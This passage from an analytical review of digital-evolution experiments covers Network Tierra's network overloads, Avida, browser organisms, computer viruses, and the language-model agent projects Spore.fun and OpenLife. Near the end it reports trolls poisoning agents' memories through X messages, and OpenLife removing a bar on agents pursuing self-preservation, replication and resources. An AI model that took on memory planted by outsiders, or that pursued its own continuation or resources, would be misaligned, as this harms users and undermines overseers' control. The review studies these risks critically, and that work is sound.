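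Ray first increased the processor time for the request instruction from one unit to ten, and made organisms die if they sent a request while an earlier reply was still waiting. Before the December test, he also had Tierra refresh the records itself and removed the check from the ancestor. But the instruction was still in the language, so mutations could reintroduce it.

In February it combined with a fault in Tierra's handling of messages. Hart called faults that made a node deadly to immigrants "tar pits", and this one worked as follows:

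1. A burst of messages reached a node faster than Tierra could process them.
2. When about 76 messages were waiting, the operating system stopped notifying Tierra of new ones. Tierra emptied the queue only when it received a notification, so it never emptied it again.
3. The organisms on the node went on living and sending messages, but every immigrant died in the queue.
4. The next apocalypse killed the inhabitants, and nobody could replace them.
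5. The apocalypse also filled the soup with random instructions and left one processor running, so that the node could still report its speed. The language now had 64 instructions, one of which sent a request. On average, therefore, one instruction in every 64 that the processor executed sent a message to another node.
6. After 24 hours without incoming messages, Tierra dropped all the other nodes from its list and fell silent.

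On one node that Ray followed, messages stopped coming in about 52 hours into the run. An apocalypse killed everything on the node some thirteen minutes later, and the node then sent out large volumes of requests, on and off, for most of a day. A node sending one request every 64 instructions would send about 150 requests a second at 9,900 instructions per second, the top speed in the project's earlier logs.

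The higher penalty could not fix this. It worked through natural selection, making wasteful organisms reproduce more slowly, but a soup of random instructions contained no organisms. Even among living organisms, a new mutant could send a burst of requests before selection removed it. Such bursts had probably filled the queues in the first place.

Ray therefore removed the request instruction from the language. To test the effect of this change, the group ran the network with the message-handling fault still in place. Very few nodes became tar pits, the spikes in traffic shrank greatly, and random soups sent almost nothing. This is good evidence that the instruction caused most of the storms. The group also repaired the fault by making Tierra check the queue regularly, whether or not it had received a notification.

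On the dead nodes, the number of cells in a random soup sometimes increased, although no immigrant could have arrived. By chance, the processor had reserved a block of memory, written something into it and executed *divide*. Ray called this pseudo-replication, because the new cells almost certainly didn't contain their mother's code. If they had, they would have multiplied until they filled the soup.

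### Bursts of emigration

A different kind of burst had no clear cause. On one node, outgoing traffic rose from about 2,000 bytes per second to almost 20,000 and stayed high for three hours. The extra traffic consisted of genomes, so organisms were leaving the node much more often than usual. They may also have been somewhat larger, but at other times the node held organisms at least as large without a burst.

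Ray's group considered whether mutants might be living in the network itself. An organism that moved on as soon as it arrived at a node would leave before the reaper could kill it. Since Tierra could send organisms only to other Tierra nodes, these "bouncers" would stay inside the reserve, but they would generate a message with every jump.

To test the idea, the group wrote a sixteen-byte bouncer that moved to a random address, and put a hundred copies on each of four nodes. The copies caused a small spike in traffic and disappeared in less than ten minutes, so Ray ruled them out as a likely explanation for the burst. The test covered only organisms that did nothing but migrate. A mutant that moved often and also reproduced could have lasted longer. Ray attributed the burst to a temporary population of much more mobile genomes, but he did not know what had made them so mobile.

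### Half of a site's traffic

A full-scale test at the end of August 1997 showed that Tierra's normal traffic was too heavy, even without the accidents that the group had blamed for earlier congestion. It overloaded the lines at sites with slow connections and caused heavy loss of messages. Faster connections could carry the traffic, but at some of those sites Tierra accounted for as much as half of all traffic in and out. Ray called the loads "unacceptable".

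The design probably made this worse as the network grew. Each node sent a request to every other node every million instructions, so one round of requests took 3,540 messages on a network of 60 nodes and 22,350 on a network of 150. On 5,000 nodes, it would have taken about 25 million, so a reserve of thousands of machines could hardly have kept this design. The August figures in Ray's reports don't separate these requests from migrating organisms, so the requests' share of the problem is unknown.

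Someone had recommended TCP to the group that spring because, unlike UDP, it slows down when a network is congested. On thirty machines inside ATR, Tierra ran about 50% faster with TCP, which surprised the group. On the international network, however, the ATR machines ran about four times as fast with UDP. The comparison is rough because the international UDP run used 156 machines and the TCP run used 98. Still, it suggests that using TCP to reduce congestion on other people's networks would have deprived the organisms of most of their processor time.

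After August, Ray planned to treat traffic within a site differently from traffic between sites, because local traffic wasn't causing trouble. Organisms would get separate instructions for the two kinds of movement. Anything going to another site would have to pass through a server that measured the total traffic and kept it under a limit.

Ray had promised something similar in 1995, when he wrote that hard limits would stop mutants from flooding the network. He first built a penalty for sending messages instead, which had been the fallback in his original argument, and the server was still only a plan after the last large test of 1997. Ray had answered the fear of escape by saying that Tierra would send every message itself, and only to other Tierra nodes. That seems to have held throughout the tests, and none of his reports describes an organism leaving the virtual machine. But the organisms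 could still congest a real network and slow it for other users, because they were allowed to send messages between nodes.

Evolution caused only some of these problems. Mutants sent the excess requests, and organisms that were more mobile probably caused the bursts of emigration. The tar pits would not have formed without a programming error, and a population migrating as Ray had intended was enough to cause the August overload.

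### How the project ended

In July 1999, Network Tierra was still not available to the public. Ray and Hart (1999), in *Tierra Tutorial*, gave two reasons for the delay. The first was limited bandwidth, which they called the project's greatest technical problem and expected to ease as broadband spread. The second was the need to control who joined the network during development. The program added any machine that contacted it to its list of nodes, so a public release would have let strangers into the group's experiments.

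They hoped to overcome both problems and release the software by the summer of 2000. They would then test it on thousands of machines before setting up the permanent reserve.

The software came out almost four years late. *Welcome to the Tierra home page* dates the release of version 6.02, "net and non-net", to 26 March 2004. *How to Get Tierra by ftp* offers the source code and ready-made programs for Windows and Linux, so anyone could have set up a network of nodes.

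By then, Ray's research had moved to other subjects. *Welcome to Tom Ray's publications* lists a 2003 chapter with Hart on differentiated organisms and, from 2004, a series of papers on the movement of simulated snake-like robots. He later wrote about psychedelic drugs and the receptors they act on. He returned to Tierra at least once, in a 2010 paper with Jie Shao on how predation maintains species diversity. A short piece called "Network Tierra" appeared in a collection in 2012.

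The list includes no report of a test on thousands of machines. Ray doesn't appear to have announced an end to the project, and the home page still carries the announcement that "The Network Tierra experiment has begun." But the project seems to have lapsed after the release, without establishing the public reserve that the software was written to create.

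## Other places to run evolving code: shared worlds, browsers and native code

Network Tierra lapsed, but researchers went on getting results from Avida on machines of their own.

Tierra's organisms share one soup and can run each other's code. In the version of Avida that Ofria and colleagues used, each organism has a virtual processor with its own memory, and its genome is written in a language of 28 instructions. An organism can exchange only numbers with its surroundings, and it needs these for the calculations that the researchers reward. The organisms could not affect anyone outside the laboratory, so the researchers did not need outsiders' consent.

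Keeping the system closed made proper controls easy. When Ofria and colleagues studied whether organisms would use two threads for different work, they also evolved populations that could use only one. They expected a second thread to speed up adaptation. In the most complex environment it slowed adaptation, although the organisms' genomes were 40% shorter. The two threads often ran the same stretch of code for different purposes, so a mutation there had to be harmless to both uses to survive. Fewer mutations did, which left selection with less variation to work on. Overlapping genes constrain some real viruses in a similar way.

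The experiment took 1,200 runs, including the single-thread controls. At about 20 hours per run on a desktop processor of the time, that comes to 24,000 hours, or nearly three years on one machine. Because the runs were independent, thirty machines could have finished them in about five weeks without any organism moving between machines. Extra computers only let Avida's researchers do more runs, whereas Ray wanted the network to be part of the organisms' world.

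Avida also did at least as well as Network Tierra on Ray's own question, whether differentiated cell types would evolve. *WebAL Comes of Age* (2016), a review by Taylor, Auerbach and colleagues of the first 21 years of artificial life on the web, notes that such types later evolved spontaneously in Avida on local clusters. It also says that Network Tierra failed to increase its number of cell types, which is hard to reconcile with Ray's report in 2000 of an increase from two to three. But Ray had written the first two types by hand, so even by his account evolution added only one.

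### Worlds that people could enter

Digital organisms can be kept away from the public internet and still interact with people. The computer scientist David Ackley worked intermittently from 1989 on a system called ccr, which he described in 1996 as a "network of worlds". He intended it as a large common environment, spread over the internet, where people and artificial agents could communicate and interact. An agent there could affect other agents and the people who had chosen to enter. This was more than Tierra's organisms could do, but much less than a program released onto the internet could.

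The system's key server started in 1996 and was still running about twenty years later. According to Taylor and colleagues, Ackley says that many of the lessons from the project have never appeared in the literature, though the project influenced his later work on machines that can grow indefinitely.

That later work moved away from the internet and towards hardware. With Elena Ackley, he argued that very large computers should be designed to tolerate random errors rather than to prevent every one. Researchers who build their own hardware don't need strangers' consent to run code on it, but they give up the free computers that attracted Ray to the internet.

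TechnoSphere, which Jane Prophet and Gordon Shelley launched in 1995, was simpler and far more popular. Visitors to a website assembled a creature from ready-made body parts and submitted it to a simulated landscape on the project's server. The landscape held 90,000 creatures at its peak in 1996. Makers got emails about important events in their creatures' lives, and when two creatures interacted, the system gave each maker the other's email address so that they could talk. The creatures were thoroughly confined, but their encounters passed personal information between strangers, a privacy problem similar to one Shimomura had raised about Tierra.

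### What moved between machines

Several later projects did send evolving creatures between members of the public. Taylor and colleagues describe these:

| Project | What moved | Route | How people took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golem@Home (2000) | Simulated robots | Directly between users' machines | Installed a screensaver |
| Creatures Docking Station (2001) | Norns, the game's creatures, which could learn and evolve | Between players' online worlds | Installed a game add-on |
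| Pfeiffer (2001) | Patterns, sent as images | From a central server to browsers | Visited a website |
| DarwinBots internet mode (2011) | Simulated "bots" | Through a file server | Switched the mode on |
| EvoPopcorn (2010s) | Small simulated animals | Between browsers, through a relay server | Visited a website |

The Golem@Home screensaver came closest to Ray's reserve. Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack of Brandeis University had been evolving robots in simulation and making real ones with a 3D printer. Their screensaver let the public contribute idle processor time to the evolution. Each copy kept a list of other users' addresses, and robots occasionally migrated between machines without passing through a central server.

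In about a year, more than 30,000 people contributed several million hours of processor time, whereas Network Tierra had used at most 156 machines. The project worked very well technically, but the robots didn't become more complex in the way Lipson and Pollack had hoped.

Golem@Home is probably the best available evidence on what Ray's reserve would have done at full size, and it is discouraging, though indirect. The migrants were robot designs rather than programs that copied themselves, and the review mentions no way for them to sense other machines or choose between them. Ray had expected complexity to come from that choice. Still, the result weakens the hope that a great many donated computers, with some migration between them, would be enough.

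EvoGrid was meant to simulate chemistry on a large distributed computer system to study the origin of life. Bruce Damer and colleagues designed it to link clusters of computers through a web-based management system. They reported first results between 2010 and 2012, and Damer then turned to more traditional research on life's origins.

### Organisms in a browser

A web browser is in some ways a safer place to run a stranger's organisms than the Tierra program was. Browsers run code from websites that users have no reason to trust, so browser makers work hard to restrict what that code can do. An organism simulated on a web page is confined by both the simulation and the browser, whereas Tierra's simulation had only the operating system as a further barrier. The browser's restrictions can also fail. Many early projects ran as Java applets, small programs embedded in a web page, and Chrome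 eventually dropped support for them amid growing security problems.

In William Langdon's Pfeiffer, visitors' computers displayed and stored evolved patterns but did hardly any of the evolving. The server held genetic descriptions of branching patterns, drew each one as an image and sent the images to visitors, who marked them as good or bad. These marks determined which patterns reproduced. The browser stored the survivors in cookies, the small records that websites leave on a visitor's computer, and patterns that people named and saved went back to the server for others to receive.

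In Luis Zaman's EvoPopcorn, evolution ran on the visitor's computer. Simple organisms competed for food in a two-dimensional arena. They died at random, and mutated offspring of the best-fed replaced them. Visitors could move the food around and watch the organisms adapt. Zaman then let organisms hop from one browser to another through a server that only relayed them.

EvoPopcorn needed no installation, which made it easy to join but weakened people's consent. Someone who downloads Tierra or a screensaver has chosen to run it, whereas someone who follows a link may not realise that the page is using their processor to run organisms from other people's browsers. The harm is small, because closing the page should stop the computation. But Taylor and colleagues also imagine organisms that persist in the browser's storage between visits, and closing the page would not remove those.

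They call this possibility artificial life "in the wild" and expect more of it, but say it can't flourish until researchers have fully addressed the danger of organisms evolving out of control. They cite a warning from Chris Langton, who had advised Ray at Los Alamos. Langton had written in the proceedings of a 1990 workshop that artificial life could have devastating consequences if its products escaped into computer networks or the biosphere. The review doesn't propose a particular safeguard.

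One experiment in the review relied on an outside service without releasing anything onto the network. In 2012 Joshua Auerbach evolved images and scored them partly by how many results Google's image search returned for each. He reasoned that people upload pictures that interest someone, so an image resembling many of those on the web should be interesting too. Google had not meant the service for automated use, and Auerbach had to limit his queries to avoid being blocked, which kept the experiment small. The review concludes that researchers should involve the owners of such services.

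### Why native code breaks so easily

The evolving programs described so far all ran inside software written to contain them. Native code has no such container, and it is hard to evolve mainly because it is brittle, the same problem that had worried the Los Alamos group.

The brittleness comes partly from how common processors read instructions, which vary in length and sit in memory with no gaps between them. A mutation that changes only a value within an instruction is usually a much smaller problem than one that changes the instruction's length. If the length changes, the processor starts reading the next instruction in the wrong place and may misread everything after it.

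*Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) compares how mutations affect programs written in different languages. In systems such as Avida, between several per cent and several tens of per cent of mutations leave a program working. In the machine code of ordinary PCs, only a fraction of a per cent of a program can be changed without breaking it.

The difference matters most when an improvement takes several steps. Suppose that 20% of mutations leave a working program in one language and 0.5% do in the other, and that some useful change needs three mutations in a row, with the program still working after each. A random sequence of three mutations survives about once in 125 tries in the first language and once in 8 million in the second, and most of the survivors will not have the useful change.

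### The PARC worm

Brittleness makes it hard for a program to adapt, but a broken program can still do harm, as John Shoch and Jon Hupp, researchers at Xerox PARC, found with the first computer worms.

They described the worms in 1982 and took the name from the "tapeworms" in John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider*. A worm was made of segments, each running on a different workstation on the laboratory's local network. It looked for idle machines and extended itself onto them. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, presents the worms simply as useful, saying they recovered file space, shut down idle workstations and delivered mail.

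According to Bontchev's *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, the worms had no way to check that a copy of themselves was intact. He writes that they often got out of control when left running overnight, and that corrupted copies crashed machines across the whole network. Shoch and Hupp had to stop the experiments. Bontchev was writing more than a decade later and at second hand, so "often" may be too strong, but his account explains how a well-meant program could cause such damage.

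The corrupted copies of the PARC worm were mutants, but nothing suggests that any of them evolved. They crashed the real workstations they ran on, whereas an organism in Tierra that mutated into nonsense normally wasted only its own slice of processor time until the reaper removed it. The network belonged to the laboratory, so the people who had to restart the machines were the experimenters' own colleagues.

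### Are computer viruses alive?

By 1990, people had been spreading self-copying native code for years without presenting it as science. In February 1990, a month after Tierra's first run, Spafford asked whether computer viruses were a form of life at the second Artificial Life workshop in Santa Fe. He published a first version of his answer, *Computer Viruses*, in 1991 and a longer one in 1994.

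He compared viruses with nine properties of life that Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin had proposed. Viruses fit some of them well. They contain a description of themselves, they alter their surroundings, and many ran reliably on more varieties of PC than most commercial software did. The number of infected systems was also roughly doubling each year.

He rejected the idea that viruses have a metabolism, because a computer uses the same energy whether it is running a virus or a game. He also doubted that they reproduce, since the computer does the copying. He argued that the blueprints for a photocopier don't reproduce, even though somebody could build the photocopier from them and use it to copy the blueprints.

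These two objections also apply to Tierra, because Ray's organisms relied on a processor to copy them and their computer used electricity whether or not they were running. Ray's organisms differ from viruses because they evolve. Programmers wrote the new strains of virus that constantly appeared. Some viruses changed their appearance with each copy, but the copies still did the same things, and a programmer had designed the method of disguise. Spafford concluded that viruses were not alive. He thought a virus that could evolve was conceivable but would probably be larger than the operating system it ran on.

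Selection can still have a large effect when people supply the variation. Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, looked at 25 years of malware, or malicious software, and found a pattern like the one in which shrubs and then trees take over an abandoned field. Changes in computing disturbed the environment, while competing malware and antivirus programs drove further change. This is compatible with Spafford's view, since a population can have an ecology even if programmers write every new species in it.

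Spafford also feared that calling viruses artificial life would encourage careless people to write more of them. He compared experiments on viruses to work with smallpox or anthrax. He wrote that releasing one as an experiment would be unethical, and also poor science because it would have no controls, no strong hypothesis and no consent from its subjects. He suggested studying viruses on specially built systems so different from ordinary computers that a virus would not work anywhere else, the same principle Ray had used to confine Tierra.

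### Cohen's useful viruses and Bontchev's objections

Fred Cohen, who formally defined the computer virus in 1983 as a graduate student, became the best-known advocate of benevolent viruses. According to the web page *Are There Good Viruses?*, he offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful virus but hadn't yet paid anyone when it was written.

Some of the disagreement came from how Cohen defined a virus. His mathematical definition covered any program that can reproduce itself in a given environment, including a compiler compiling its own source code or a file manager copying itself. By that definition, useful viruses obviously exist. Most people used "virus" to mean a program that arrives uninvited and attaches itself to other programs. Bontchev, a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg, thought this difference was the main cause of the conflict.

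He had asked members of an online virus forum why they disliked the idea of a good virus, and he arranged their answers into twelve objections. Several concern control. A virus writer can't know which machines the virus will reach, some of which may not exist yet, and so can't test it on them. If the writer later finds a bug, recalling every copy is almost impossible. The virus also uses other people's memory and processor time and changes their data without permission.

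Even a mild virus can cause problems. Bontchev's centre heard from a lawyer with poor sight who relied on special software to enlarge his documents. A fairly harmless virus infected his computer, and the software's maker refused to give him any support until he had removed it.

Harold Thimbleby had already developed "liveware", which spread between computers but announced itself and asked for permission before acting. Bontchev didn't think asking for permission was a sufficient remedy. He imagined a hospital computer that urgently needs to start a program to keep a patient alive, but is delayed by a virus asking for permission to infect that program first.

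Bontchev was less hostile to Cohen than his title suggests, despite the seemingly decisive objection that an ordinary program could do any useful job a virus could do, without the risks of replication. He agreed that a self-copying program could be acceptable if it entered a computer only when invited, left other programs alone, used negligible resources and was easy for an owner to switch off. His main example was antivirus software that copied its own updates to a company's computers as they logged in. This software met Cohen's definition of a virus, though hardly anyone would have called it one.

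Ray's reserve meets most of these conditions, but the traffic in the 1997 tests fails the one on resources.

The argument that replication is unnecessary applies to a virus that compresses files, because an ordinary program can do the same job. An experiment on evolution does need something that replicates, so the experimenter has to show that the replication needs other people's computers, and Avida's results make that harder to show.

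Later attempts at good worms did not strengthen Cohen's case. Welchia spread by exploiting a flaw in Windows in order to repair it. eWeek concluded that such worms are illegal, invade privacy, use up resources and may open new holes in the machines they are supposed to protect. ESET, a security company, turned the old objections into a checklist for governments thinking of deploying their own malicious code.

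### Could malware evolve by itself?

Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami returned to the possibility Spafford had considered and put aside. Christoph Adami had helped develop Avida, and Péter Ször worked for the security company Symantec, so between them they knew both digital evolution and real malware.

Attackers produced more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007, and as far as Iliopoulos and colleagues knew, people had designed all of them. Many altered their own appearance but behaved the same way from one generation to the next, so a defence that recognised the behaviour would stop every variant. Because no variant would survive by doing something new, selection could not build new abilities. Iliopoulos and colleagues had found no malware that evolved by itself, apart from some failed attempts and what they called a hint.

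They thought this might not last. They agreed that mutating machine code directly was close to hopeless, but argued on theoretical grounds that malware could vary without such mutations.

They also answered the objection that evolution needs millions of years. In a long experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, one population evolved the ability to use a new food, citrate, after about 31,500 generations. Computer viruses copy themselves so quickly that they could reach that many generations within weeks.

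The number of generations seems the weakest part of the case. Ray had designed Tierra's language to be evolvable, yet thousands of generations in his week-long test brought no lasting change in size. Running many generations quickly helps only if enough variants work and some are better. Iliopoulos and colleagues made this point in their list of requirements for complex evolution. They offered a model and examples from the history of malware, but no experiment in which a program had evolved a new ability outside a simulator.

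They acknowledged that evolving malware might be disastrous and that they didn't know whether any defence would work against it. It might also evolve into mostly harmless forms, as diseases often do, or share some common feature that detectors could learn to recognise. The safe way to find out would be to run it on the kind of incompatible machine that Spafford recommended. But the machine's designers would have to choose how well its language tolerated mutation, and that choice could largely determine the result.

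## Language-model agents released as artificial life

Ray had needed volunteers to donate processor time, but by 2024 a program could rent a computer. A language-model agent could keep notes from one session to the next, post from its own social media account and spend money from a digital wallet. If it earned enough to pay its hosting bill, it could keep running without a volunteer or a research grant. Its environment could be the real internet, including the people who use it.

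Two projects released language-model agents as artificial life. Spore.fun, launched on 25 December 2024, bred agents that issued their own cryptocurrency. OpenLife, begun in March 2026, gave six agents money to live on and recorded what they did with it. Both are open-environment experiments, meaning that the organisms deal with the real internet, its markets or its users.

### How a program can have its own money

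A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so no single owner can alter it. A token is a unit on this record that people can hold and trade, and anyone can issue one. A person or program needs only a secret key to spend from a blockchain account, whereas a bank would ask for proof of identity.

Whoever runs an ordinary server can read the agent's key and could use it to empty the agent's wallet or write posts in its name. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor where a program can run without the machine's owner reading its memory or changing its code. It can also give outsiders a signed proof of which program is running. Experimenters want this partly because spectators otherwise can't tell an independent agent from a person typing.

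One early attempt was a smart contract, a program that a blockchain stores and runs. Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami wanted to make an artificial agent that lived for itself and not as a tool for humans (*Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain*, 2024). They ran the contract in 2022 on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain and reported that it worked. Coins on a test network have no value, so the contract had not yet needed to earn real money.

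Language models made it easier for agents to attract real money. Terminal of Truths, an agent that the researcher Andy Ayrey started as performance art, posted absurd and provocative messages on X. Hu and Rong report that it received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. A meme coin linked to it reached a valuation of $1 billion in December 2024. Meme coins are tokens with no business behind them, so their prices depend almost entirely on attention. ElizaOS, a free software framework, then let other people build similar agents.

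### The life cycle of a Spore.fun agent

Spore.fun ran on ElizaOS. Its creator, Marvin Tong, had founded Phala, a company that rents out trusted execution environments. Tong's launch essay, *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?* (2024), argues that an AI designed by humans will have human limits, just as wolves could not raise a human child to its full potential, and concludes that only AI should create AI. Tong hoped for millions of agents and eventually for artificial general intelligence, and told readers not to invest their money lightly. The agents paid to use Phala's servers, and the experiment also advertised those servers, since Phala's website presents the project as an example of what customers can build.

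The project had ten "commandments", which 0xjs, a writer for the cryptocurrency press, listed when the experiment was six days old. Together with Hu and Rong's description, they give this life cycle:

1. The agent issues a token on Pump.fun, a site for launching meme coins, and buys 10.1% of the supply. It keeps 10% and gives 0.1% to ai16z, an investment group started by the creator of ElizaOS.
2. From inside the trusted execution environment, it sets up an X account and begins posting to attract buyers.
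3. It pays Phala for computing out of its token wealth.
4. If the token's valuation reaches $500,000, the agent may reproduce. It sells some tokens to fund a child and copies its own settings into the child with random changes. The child issues a token of its own and gives the parent 5% of the supply.
5. If the valuation doesn't reach $500,000 within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent destroys itself, and any money left goes to a common treasury.

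The settings covered such things as how often the agent posted and the style of its prompts.

The valuation is the token's latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. If there are a billion tokens and someone has just paid $0.0005 for one, the valuation is $500,000, although buyers may have spent far less than that in total. The price would collapse if all the holders tried to sell.

*Conversable Complexity* (2026), a survey of language-model agents as artificial life, states that selection in Spore.fun came from the outside environment and not from a predefined benchmark. This is true of the traders, whom nobody had scripted, but a subroutine decided which agents could reproduce by comparing each one with a predefined benchmark of $500,000. Ray had avoided any such score in Tierra.

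Humans also had more say than the first commandment allowed. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes votes in which holders of the parent's token decided the characteristics and purpose of its children, which is closer to breeding than to natural selection.

### Fourteen agents and one survivor

Hu and Rong studied the experiment between January and April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, 16,268 of them replies to other accounts. They also used blockchain records to trace launches, prices and deaths, and interviewed two core developers for an hour each. The posts came from only one agent, and the developers had an interest in how the experiment was portrayed. The study is therefore more reliable on what happened to the tokens than on why the agents behaved as they did.

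The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve. The third generation had six agents, the fourth had four and the fifth had one. By 18 May 2025, only the original was still running. Its token was valued at $1.1 million, more than 97% below the $40 million figure 0xjs gave six days after the launch.

In Tierra, by contrast, shorter descendants soon overtook the ancestor. If selection had been improving Spore.fun's agents, some of the later ones should have outlasted the first. However, the market for meme coins slumped during the experiment, which may be why the later agents died. Either way, the run did not show open-ended evolution, as Hu and Rong acknowledge.

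### Snipers

On Pump.fun, a token's price rises as people buy it, so the first buyers pay the least. Traders called snipers, many of them using bots, compete to be first. Blockchain records are public, and the snipers watched the wallets that would fund the next child. When the parent launched a child's token, the snipers bought up the initial supply in the same block, the batch of transactions the blockchain processes together. Ordinary buyers missed the low prices, and the child agent did not get the money it needed.

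Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out "Generation 1". They must be numbering launches rather than generations in the family tree, since the original agent survived.

The developers' first patch spread the money over seven candidate launches and kept the one that snipers had affected least. This hurt legitimate buyers who had backed one of the other six. They called it a "pre-announced rug", a reference to the rug pull, a fraud in which a token's creators take the money and disappear. A second patch made the agent launch candidates at random, watch who was buying and abandon any launch that looked suspicious. The agent published the token's address only when the early buyers seemed to be ordinary people.

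Hu and Rong compare this with the arms race between hosts and parasites in Tierra. But Tierra's resistant hosts arose by mutation, whereas Spore.fun's developers wrote both of its defences. People also wrote the snipers' bots, so the arms race was between two groups of programmers, with the agents as targets. The agents probably would not have evolved a defence in time, because a resistant mutant is unlikely to arise soon enough in a population of fourteen.

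### Insults in a sealed memory

The agents stored every mention, reply and quotation they received on X, and this material influenced their later posts. Trolls found that if they repeated a derisive phrase often enough, an agent would start using it. In a similar earlier case, Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive posts within hours of its release.

The agent's memory was inside the trusted execution environment, which kept the server's owner from tampering with it. But anyone with an X account could add to the memory by sending a message.

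Unlike Ray's organisms, which could not write to each other's memory, the Spore.fun agents had no barrier between what they read and what they remembered. Hu and Rong consider this openness necessary because memory was the only part of an agent that the outside world could directly change.

### Why Adam and Eve disagreed

Adam and Eve ran identical code but responded differently when a developer proposed giving their offspring "community DNA", or traits that human followers had suggested. Adam posted that he wanted "no human-interaction features" in his children's bloodline, while Eve welcomed the idea.

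Tong then gave the two family lines different rules based on the disagreement. Adam's descendants would launch with no protection against snipers, so that most would die and a few might succeed spectacularly. Eve's descendants would accept proposals from humans, limit how much any one person could contribute, and reserve fixed shares of their money for trading, running costs and payments to the parent.

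Hu and Rong call this "emergent self-determination", but they also explain why it shows no intention. A language model produces text that fits the text it receives. The software gave it material from each agent's memory, and because Adam's conversations had differed from Eve's, the same model produced different answers for the two agents.

Chance alone may explain the disagreement, because these models choose their words partly at random. Adam might have answered like Eve if the developer had asked again. Hu and Rong note that nobody can reproduce the exact sequence of events, but one could still test whether the agents' memories caused the disagreement by asking each agent the question a hundred times, then swapping their memories and repeating the test. If the answers moved with the memories, experience would explain the disagreement. If both agents gave a similar mixture of answers throughout,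 the disagreement would be an accident that Tong made permanent.

### What the agents could inherit

All the agents in Spore.fun used the same language model, which had been trained before any of them existed. Their language abilities came from that training, and mutations could not alter the model. Inherited variation was limited to a file of settings.

Hu and Rong regard memory as the main driver of evolution in the experiment. But they describe reproduction as copying the parent's settings, and they don't report that children also received its memories. If the children didn't, what Adam had absorbed from strangers could reach his descendants only through Tong's rules or a vote.

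Valuation also probably did not measure anything an agent had inherited. One of the developers recalled that the market was "so hot" that speculators put large sums into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost immediately after launch. Neither agent had had time to do much by then. Buyers were presumably paying for the connection with a famous parent. That connection could pass to a child, but mutations in the settings could not improve it.

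A rule from animal breeding, R = h²S, illustrates the difficulty. Here R is how far offspring exceed the average, S is how far their chosen parents exceed it, and h² is the share of the variation that comes from inherited differences. Suppose successful agents have ten times the typical valuation and inherited settings account for 5% of the variation. On a scale where each tenfold increase counts as 1, S is 1 and R is 0.05, so the children's valuations would be about 12% higher than typical. Nobody could have detected such an effect among thirteen births in a market where the best-known token lost 97% of its value in five months.

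The agents did face problems on the internet that no designer had planned. This is the study's best evidence for using an open environment, since the snipers and trolls would not have turned up in a laboratory. But open-ended evolution also requires the organisms to adapt, and in Spore.fun the developers did most of the adapting. Researchers also do not need a public market to study whether language-model agents keep producing novelty. *TerraLingua* (2026) studies this in an ecology of agents that have no objective set in advance.

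### OpenLife's society of processes

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) places an agent in the real world, among people, services and markets that no experimenter designed, and studies whether the agent's own activity helps it continue existing. Masumori and colleagues call this approach "open-world artificial life". They do not breed their agents or select among mutated copies, so the agents are not digital organisms in the sense that Tierra's were.

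A language model by itself is poorly suited to this because it retains nothing between sessions. OpenLife surrounds it with other programs, which the paper calls a society of processes. They work together roughly like this:

1. While the agent is at rest, sensor programs collect messages, news and the wallet balance and summarise them in a file.
2. Other processes sort its memories, list things it could do now and pose a single question for it to reflect on.
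3. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent. The software loads files describing who the agent is and how it should act, and the model reads them.
4. The model acts through tools, for instance by writing an article or sending a message. Each call to the model costs money, and the software deducts it from the agent's budget.
5. Afterwards, the processes store what happened and judge in words how it went. The agent can rewrite the files that its next session will start from.

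The files are the closest thing OpenLife has to heredity. Each session passes a description of itself to the next, sometimes with changes. But only one session follows each, so different versions do not compete.

The memory is a network of short statements. The model links statements according to their meaning and sets the strength of each link, whereas many similar systems strengthen a link whenever two things occur together. After about ten weeks, the main part of the first agent's network had 2,690 items and 10,210 links. In a test with twelve questions, answers from this memory scored 2.53 out of 3 for relevance. Giving the model an index of the whole memory led to a score of 2.36 and used 28 times as much text per question. With so few questions, the reduction in text is more convincing than the difference in relevance.

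The budget stands in for metabolism. An agent that runs out of money dies, at least in the sense that nothing wakes it again. Masumori and colleagues intend the budget to give the agent something at stake, because events can be good or bad for its continued existence.

### Six agents on an allowance

The first agent, later named sami, started on 27 March 2026 with $600, according to its own post, *Week 1* (sami openlife, 2026). Five more followed. Two of the six ran on Claude, two on Gemini, one on GPT and one on a smaller model on a local machine. A seventh agent, kei, had the job of changing the code under human supervision and did not have to support itself.

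Sami almost died in its first days because its heartbeat woke it every five minutes, or up to 288 times a day, and it spent most of its daily budget waking up, finding nothing to do and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent chose its name and rewrote its self-description as a greeting to its next session, ending with "Start reading here." Masumori and colleagues read this as evidence that a threat to an agent's existence can change how it describes itself, but not as proof of a stable identity.

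The experiment tested whether agents could earn their survival, but in this run none earned enough to replace what it spent. From 9 May the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day, which they called a basic income. Masumori and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the agents, which were poor at finding useful work for themselves, although the same models solve assigned problems well. They also attribute it to the internet, which offered agents almost no way to earn money.

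The agents became more active on their own initiative. Masumori and colleagues examined about 10,500 messages on Discord, the chat service that the agents shared with the researchers. They counted a message as a reaction if someone else had written in the previous fifteen minutes, and as spontaneous if not. Nearly all the early messages were reactions, but by the end most were spontaneous. The measure is crude, since an agent's reply to an old message would count as spontaneous if the agent woke and answered it half an hour later.

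A more serious complication is that the researchers changed the agents' instructions in late April. Until then, the instructions from OpenClaw, the software on which OpenLife is built, described each agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals and barred it from pursuing self-preservation, replication, resources or power. The researchers removed this and described the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". Spontaneous activity then rose steeply, and Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate what emerged from what they had asked for.

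The date is also uncertain. The post on the first week dates the removal of the restriction to day 5, when there was only one agent. The researchers may have changed sami's instructions first and everyone's later. If so, the activity before late April already included an agent without the restriction, and comparing the two periods would be a weaker test of the restriction's effect than it appears.

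### Did the agents become individuals?

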